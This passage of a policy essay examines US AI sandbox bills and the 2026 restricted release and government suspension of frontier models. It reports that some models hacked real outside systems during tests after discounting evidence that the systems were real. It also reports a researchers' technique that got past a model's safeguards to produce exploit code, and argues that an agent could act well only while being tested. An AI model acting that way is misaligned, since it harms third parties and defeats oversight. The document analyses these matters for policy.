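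The company must post a public notice, for instance on a website, explaining that the product is offered on a trial basis, what risks the agency identified and where to complain. The notice must also state that customers can still sue. But the company does not have to show the notice to each customer, so someone whose loan application the software rejects may never see it. The company also does not have to publish the product's error rate or past incidents.

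In a two-year term, the company reports to the Director 40 days after the start, 30 days after the halfway point and 30 days before the end. It must give the number of consumers, any unexpected risks, any incidents and the benefits of the waiver. Nobody has to set criteria for success beforehand or compare these consumers with people whom the ordinary rule still protects. The company could report few incidents because few consumers recognised a bad decision.

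Each year the Director would also send Congress a list of regulations to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. Any member could introduce the list as a resolution. A committee could hold it for only ten legislative days, and senators could not filibuster it. This procedure could shorten the kind of delay that South Korean companies faced.

The repeal list is much broader than the evidence from the trials, though. The Director may recommend repealing any covered regulation "for any reason", and must explain why Congress should amend or repeal rules that agencies had refused to waive. Safe operation under a waiver is also weak evidence for repeal, because the company had to follow its agreement. A factory robot might have been safe only because the agreement required a human supervisor. If Congress repealed the rule, the next manufacturer would not have to follow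 it or provide a supervisor.

### Cruz's case and his critics

Cruz argues that outdated federal rules hold back useful AI and that the United States is in a race with China. In an opening statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he said that a sandbox is "NOT a free pass" and that negligence, contract and consumer protection law would still apply. He is largely right, because a waiver leaves statutes and private claims in place. He also said, "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI." This is hard to reconcile with a bill that lets companies use AI to do things that a regulation forbids.

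Cruz has a good argument where a rule fits AI badly. Kraus cites the Foundation for American Innovation's complaint that many transport regulations assume a human operator. The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* supports sandboxes as a way to find better policies where existing rules constrain new products. Kraus agrees that slow regulation has real drawbacks, but he thinks self-driving cars arguably need new standards, and he criticises the bill for not giving priority to changing rules over removing them. He adds that deregulation is not the only way to compete with China. One proposal, for example, would strengthen American controls on chip exports by requiring location tracking on advanced AI chips.

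The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published in September 2026, calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation." The Department of Education had already granted broad waivers under the No Child Left Behind Act, but it administered that law, whereas the bill would let OSTP overrule agencies across the government.

Goodwin warns in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that the White House could hand out exemptions as political favours, with little oversight. The bill does provide some checks by requiring OSTP to send Congress an annual report that names every company with a waiver and describes any harm to the public, and by allowing courts to review agencies' decisions. However, nobody has to publish a company's application before the decision, so competitors and consumer groups might learn of it too late to object. The risk of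 favouritism is serious because a waiver could give a company a large advantage over rivals that must still follow the rule.

In a joint letter, the Writers Guild of America West and other groups object that ten years is far longer than a pilot could need. Supporters can answer that a company will not invest in a product it may soon have to withdraw. That would justify a long maximum term, but not renewals that the Director must grant without evidence that the product works. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen says the SANDBOX Act "treats Americans as test subjects." This criticism is fair in one respect, because the bill requires only a public notice, not the consent that people in a drug trial must give.

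The bill might have less practical effect than either side expects because, as Kraus notes, the Trump administration has already been withdrawing some of the rules that companies would ask to waive. Legisletter's *S. 2750* lists no action since the day Cruz introduced the bill, when it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, which he chairs.

### AI Innovation Labs in the CLARITY Act

The proposal for financial firms has had more bipartisan support. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced it as a standalone bill in July 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025). A revised version appeared in the July 2026 text of the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act*. The Federal Reserve and five other financial regulators would each set up an "AI Innovation Lab", and firms could apply from one year after the bill became law. The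 revised version leaves out the Securities and Exchange Commission, which the original included.

A firm would name a regulation, propose another way to comply with it, and suggest an end date and limits on the project's size. The regulator would have to approve the project if the firm showed that it "more likely than not" met the bill's tests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists consumer protection among the safeguards that applicants must maintain, but the bill's text is weaker. The firm would have to explain how it would manage the project's risks, yet it could satisfy the public-benefit test by improving access to a financial product. A lender might pass that test by offering expensive loans to people who previously could not borrow.

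The regulator has 120 days to decide and can take another 120. If it has not decided by then, the application takes effect automatically. An approved project must run for at least a year, and the section sets no maximum. The same bill contains a separate sandbox for securities and commodities firms, which lasts two years, plus one more only if the firm is making progress towards leaving the sandbox.

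Regulators could respond to danger more easily than under the SANDBOX Act. They could ask a federal court to stop an "active" project that posed an immediate danger to consumers or a risk to financial markets, even if the firm had complied with its terms. They could still act against fraud, market manipulation and unsafe or unsound practices. But the power to go to court appears among the provisions on denied applications, so a firm could argue that this power does not apply to approved projects. Congress should move the provision if it wants to avoid that argument in an emergency.

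The section does not require firms to tell customers about the trial, and the regulators' annual reports may not name participants. This would make it very difficult for outsiders to check the trials. For example, the campaign group that tested Upstart's loan prices could do so only because it knew which lender to test.

In July 2026 Americans for Financial Reform (2026) and 77 other organisations asked senators to remove the section. They warned of discrimination in lending, abusive debt collection and accounts frozen by software errors, and pointed out that financial firms already use AI under existing law. Their letter overstated the section's reach in claiming that firms could get full waivers of civil rights and consumer protection laws, because the section covers regulations, not statutes. But regulations often contain the detailed duties that make a statute enforceable. Americans for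 Financial Reform's *AI Sandbox or Quicksand* also objects that firms would choose their own terms. Firms would write the first draft of those terms, though regulators could add conditions.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* describes another letter, timed for the Senate's vote on the CLARITY Act on 15 September. The bill needed 60 votes to advance but failed 49 to 50, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*. All the Democrats and four Republicans opposed it. The vote was on the whole cryptocurrency bill, so it shows little about support for the AI section. Democrats then won control of both chambers from January. Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, thinks the bill is unlikely to pass before then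 and expects Democrats to revise it instead.

### Waivers that need no new federal law

Utah and Texas have set up their own sandboxes without waiting for Congress. The Texas sandbox, under an AI law that took effect in January 2026, lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months with relief from some state rules.

Federal agencies can also exempt their own AI from safeguards. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as whether someone receives a benefit. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, and give people a way to challenge its decisions.

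An agency's chief AI officer can waive one of these practices for a particular system after concluding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical work. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. Pilot projects can be exempt without a waiver if they are limited in scale and duration and the officer certifies and tracks them. An agency that publishes few waivers might therefore still be running pilots without every safeguard.

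This arrangement lets an agency move quickly when a safeguard would do more harm than good, for example when a long test would delay an urgent warning system. But the official who grants the exemption works for the agency that wants to use the AI system. An outside reviewer would be most useful for pilots that decide benefits or guide police, since the people affected often cannot switch to another provider.

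## Restricted release of frontier models, 2023 to 2026

The federal bills would let companies ask for relief from existing rules. But no American law requires a company to get permission before it releases a frontier model, so developers have no such rule to seek an exemption from. Since 2023 some experts and politicians have proposed a licence modelled on drug approval, but Congress has not created one. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, voluntarily restricted a model, and the US government used export controls to suspend access to the next models.

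### Licensing AI like a drug

The emeritus professor Gary Marcus called for an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI" at a congressional hearing in 2023. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a framework published that year. Microsoft and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported forms of licensing too. The proposals differed on whether a company would need a licence to train a model, release it or run a large data centre.

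Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, criticize the debate for relying mostly on vague metaphors. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The power to require tests and the power to withhold approval strengthen each other. A firm tests more because it needs the regulator's consent, and it has reason to behave well because it will need consent for its next product too. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report some test results but gave nobody the power to refuse a release.

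### Where models differ from drugs

Carpenter and Ezell set out six conditions that have made approval regulation workable for medicines. General-purpose models meet most of them only in part.

The regulator has to know what it is approving. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, so researchers can pool the experiences of thousands of patients who took it. A customer can retrain a model on new examples (fine-tuning) or connect it to tools that let it do more. Either change can make the model more dangerous, and nobody has settled when the result counts as a new product. A model can also cause harm before its developer sells it, because a thief could copy it and use it, whereas a failed drug usually goes unused. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether large training runs should need approval as well.

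The regulator also has to know which firms to regulate. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, which makes this easier, but cheaper methods could bring in many smaller groups. Companies that build products on a model often did not train it, and may lack the skill or access to test it properly.

The risks of AI are harder to measure than those of drugs. Drug reviewers know to look for harms such as liver damage and can estimate their probability from large trials, but nobody has comparable statistics for the worst harms from AI. Developers rely on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which assumed too small a fall in house prices. Red teams can miss a danger that nobody has imagined, and a model may behave better in a test than in use.

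Clinical trials are hard to hide because hospitals, funders and outside scientists take part in them. Even so, five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 study commitments (31%). Banking is easier to supervise, partly because American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, but frontier AI developers face no similar oversight.

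Companies also struggle to sell a new drug secretly, since insurers pay only for listed products. Large training runs are hard to hide too, because they use so much computing power that the data centre's owner can notice them. Fine-tuning an existing model uses far less computing power, so it is easier to hide, and a developer in another country may escape the rules altogether.

The FDA relies on doctors to decide which patients receive a drug, and on courts to hear claims from patients it injures. No licensed profession decides who may use an AI model and for what.

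Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles to licensing are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They do not conclude that licensing is impossible, since American drug regulation took most of a century to develop. But they acknowledge that gradual learning is a poor strategy if society cannot recover from the first severe accident.

Measurement is less of a problem for hacking than for other dangers, because testers can count the software flaws a model finds and check whether its attack code works. A government could therefore set a threshold for hacking ability long before it knows how to measure, say, a model's willingness to deceive its users.

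### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was very good at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations received access. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. With a general release, attackers could have looked for the same flaws before they were fixed.

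Confidentiality agreements at first limited what partners could share about their findings, but Anthropic relaxed them in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that partners may now inform regulators, the press and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. The change mattered because a flaw in widely used code also endangers companies outside the programme.

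Anthropic had said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally. On 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It gave the restricted group Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor Fable 5's conversations. If a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model answers instead and the user receives a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

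In more than 1,000 hours of testing, an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic expected somebody to find one eventually, and it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

These releases had some of the parts of an investigational exemption, but Anthropic had designed nearly all of them itself.

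| Part | Investigational drug | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Fable 5 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of users | The company and its investigators, under a plan that the FDA and an ethics board review | Anthropic | Open to the public |
| Compensating safeguard | Consent, ethics review and small early trials | Selection of organisations that defend software | Classifiers and a weaker substitute model |
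| Learning condition | Yearly reports to the FDA, and reports of serious unexpected reactions within 7 or 15 days | Anthropic's promise of a public report within 90 days | 30 days of stored data for Anthropic's own investigations |
| Expiry date | None, but the FDA can end an inactive permission | None | None |
| Power to stop | The company or the FDA | Anthropic | Anthropic, and the government through export controls |

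Anthropic was well placed to judge which organisations could use Mythos Preview to protect the most people. But three of its partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to its models, and a company left out of the programme could not appeal to a regulator. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and planned to charge afterwards, whereas a drug company needs the FDA's permission to charge for an experimental drug.

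Anthropic could also learn little about misuse from the restricted group. Security teams at large companies do not want to attack power grids, so their good behaviour does not show how well safeguards would hold up against criminals. In April Anthropic planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous model. This is a sensible equivalent of an early drug trial, because a failure would do less damage.

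### Three days on the market

On 12 June the Commerce Department put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the department's letter covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons. The restriction also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order didn't give details of the government's concern. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it cut off access to the models for all of them. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls of this kind.

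The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including some of its own weaker models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a strong interest in getting that result, but other researchers could repeat the tests. If the result is right, the suspension did not keep this particular ability from anyone.

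On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American companies and federal agencies, which numbered more than 100 according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

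When Commerce lifted the controls, it required Anthropic to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. This comes close to a conditional exemption, although the reported terms include no expiry date, deadline for reports or right of appeal.

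The episode showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model, one that runs on computers the developer controls or rents, on the day it receives an order. By comparison, Richardson-Merrell took almost eight months to recall thalidomide. But the government's order was cruder than California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving, because Anthropic could not apply it to foreigners alone.

It was also hard to tell whether politics affected the government's treatment of Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A published standard would have let outsiders check whether the government was treating Anthropic like other developers. However, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI delayed the public launch. OpenAI's chief executive,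 Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

### Thirty days for the government

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order meant to make such interventions more orderly. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's hacking skills make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government can choose together. The 30 days end when those partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

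The order is voluntary and does not authorise mandatory licensing. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Trump refused to sign that draft on 21 May, hours before the planned ceremony. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns.

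The FDA also has 30 days to review a new drug trial, but it can forbid the trial. The order does not provide for a refusal or say what should happen if the NSA finds a serious danger just before the 30 days end. The government can still threaten to use export controls, as developers learned in June. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) goes further and calls the result a licensing system.

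Officials finalised the framework in August, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reports that under it, the government asks companies to share previews of powerful models. Officials had not published the framework by mid-October, so, as Conner points out, outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether developers may also share a model with foreign governments. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), the large companies have read the framework, but the government largely left out open-source developers. A coalition from the left and right wants the government to publish the framework.

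Keeping the benchmark's questions secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train its model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. That reason does not apply to the procedure. A small company needs to know whether the framework applies to it, whom to contact and how long a review takes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence to replace "institutional faith", and the government cannot provide such evidence while the framework is hidden.

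### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would apply mainly to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, describe each model's abilities and safeguards, and report serious incidents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, would receive $100 million a year and license private auditors to check the companies.

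Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but a company can comply by publishing a few general statements, and Bullock thinks Elon Musk's xAI has done so. The draft would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these documents. It would also let CAISI make rules on auditors' conflicts of interest, because auditors paid by the companies they inspect may compete to be lenient.

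The draft provides for disclosure and learning but does not require permission to release a model. A company could release a model even after an auditor had found its safeguards inadequate, and Bullock finds it unclear whether anyone could then make the company improve them. In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, the government would get the tests but no power to veto a release. The government would at least build up staff and rules that a later licensing law could use.

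In exchange, the draft would impose a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Bullock thinks courts would read the ban so broadly that the draft would do more harm than good, and wants Congress to narrow the ban. The House Democrats' AI commission declined to support the text, while the Republican majority leader, Steve Scalise, worried that it protected innovation too little. Obernolte and Trahan had not formally introduced it by July, and the Senate had no comparable proposal. Any bill they introduced now would face the same January deadline as the SANDBOX Act.

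### Tests that reached real systems

Developers have to test dangerous models, and a licence for release would not cover what goes wrong during those tests. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real and carried on. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt by the models to conceal it.

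CNN reported that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026), and Google confirmed that its models had entered companies' systems too. The White House finished its framework for voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities only weeks after such breaches (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

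The companies whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part in a trial, just as pedestrians around a driverless car have not. The models could harm these companies without having any customers. If testing itself is dangerous, conditions must apply before release. A regulator could require someone outside the test team to confirm that the test computers cannot reach the internet. It could also require the developer to stop the test and notify any victim as soon as it discovers a breach.

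### Conditions a regulator could reuse

A cap on users can limit the harm from ordinary mistakes, but the regulator has to choose the right thing to count. Anthropic limited the number of organisations with access to Mythos Preview, but some of them are enormous. Its $100 million in credits would buy 800 billion output tokens (short pieces of text) at the highest price it planned to charge. A regulator would also need to cap how much each organisation uses the model and check who is using it, since one criminal with access could do more damage than thousands of careless engineers.

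Staged access, as used in drug trials, can also be applied to AI, provided that each stage tests something the next one depends on. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced its single restricted group with a programme of three tiers, for which security professionals can apply. Anthropic can now give a small security firm access to fewer of a model's abilities than a company that protects a national power grid. The programme would be more like a drug trial if Anthropic had to meet a published target, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks, before admitting the next group.

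Incident reports need an agreed scale of severity. In June Anthropic regarded the Amazon technique as minor, but the government treated it as grounds for a suspension. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. By the company's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same thing. A regulator could base reporting deadlines on these scores, as the FDA bases its deadlines on the severity of drug reactions. Anthropic has promised only to notify the government "quickly" of significant jailbreaks. Someone independent would also need to check the scores, because the developer has a reason to understate them.

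Version control means recording exactly which model people are using and testing it again when it changes. Cloud companies already do part of this for their customers. Google Cloud, for instance, commits in *Claude Fable 5* to keeping that model available until at least June 2027. But a regulator needs more than the model's name, because Fable 5 returned in July under the same name with a different classifier, which changed what users could get from it. A permission should therefore identify the safeguards along with the model. An emergency fix should go live first and be tested immediately afterwards.

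### Weights that nobody can recall

All these conditions depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, change it and pass on copies.

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the order of 12 June would have achieved very little, because the company could have taken down only its own copy. Anthropic's classifiers are separate programs, so users could have run the model without them, and Anthropic could not have inspected those users' conversations for misuse. Users could also have weakened any refusals built into the model by fine-tuning it. Researchers are working on models that resist such changes, but Carpenter and Ezell treat it as an open question how far this will help.

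Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, so a regulator has to decide beforehand whether to allow it, and a limited trial loses most of its value. The developer could still offer the model on its own computers for some months and publish the weights only if nothing serious happened. That would show much of what the model can do, but less of what people could do with it after removing the safeguards. Testers would therefore have to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes and measure the result before the weights are published.

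This does not mean governments should forbid open release in general. Outside researchers can study a model more thoroughly if they have its weights, and customers keep access even if the developer or a government changes its mind. After the June suspension, some European lawmakers complained that Washington had a "kill switch". Publishing a model adds little danger if people can already download an equally capable one. The case for restriction is strongest for the first model with a dangerous new ability. Such a model also needs protection from theft, because stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones.

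### Those who want no gate and those who want a ban

Libertarian critics of licensing would rely on self-regulation, existing duties of care and lawsuits over actual harm. Trump argued differently when he shelved the draft order in May, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). Another objection is that large companies would find a licence easier to obtain because they can afford the lawyers and the tests.

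These are real drawbacks, especially for a model that turns out to be harmless. But lawsuits work badly if the damage is too large for a company to pay, or if nobody can trace an attack to the model that helped with it. Carpenter and Ezell add that approval and liability can coexist, as they do for drugs. The administration ruled out mandatory licensing on 2 June, then stopped a product on 12 June without a procedure that the company could have followed beforehand. This also weakens the argument that rejecting mandatory approval leaves developers free to release what they like. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

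Others think no trial can make some systems acceptable. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable AI agent with long-term goals could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. They would therefore bar developers from building such agents. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, as *Reason* magazine reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

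The test incidents support part of this view, because they show that developers do not always control the conditions of their own experiments, but they do not show that a ban should cover every frontier model. Mythos Preview could have helped attackers, but it also found old flaws that defenders then repaired. A ban in April would have left those flaws unrepaired for another developer's model to find. Carpenter and Ezell caution against choosing the most restrictive rule merely because someone can imagine the end of the world. A ban would also require much of what a licence requires: a definition of the forbidden system, a way to detect secret training, and cooperation from other countries.
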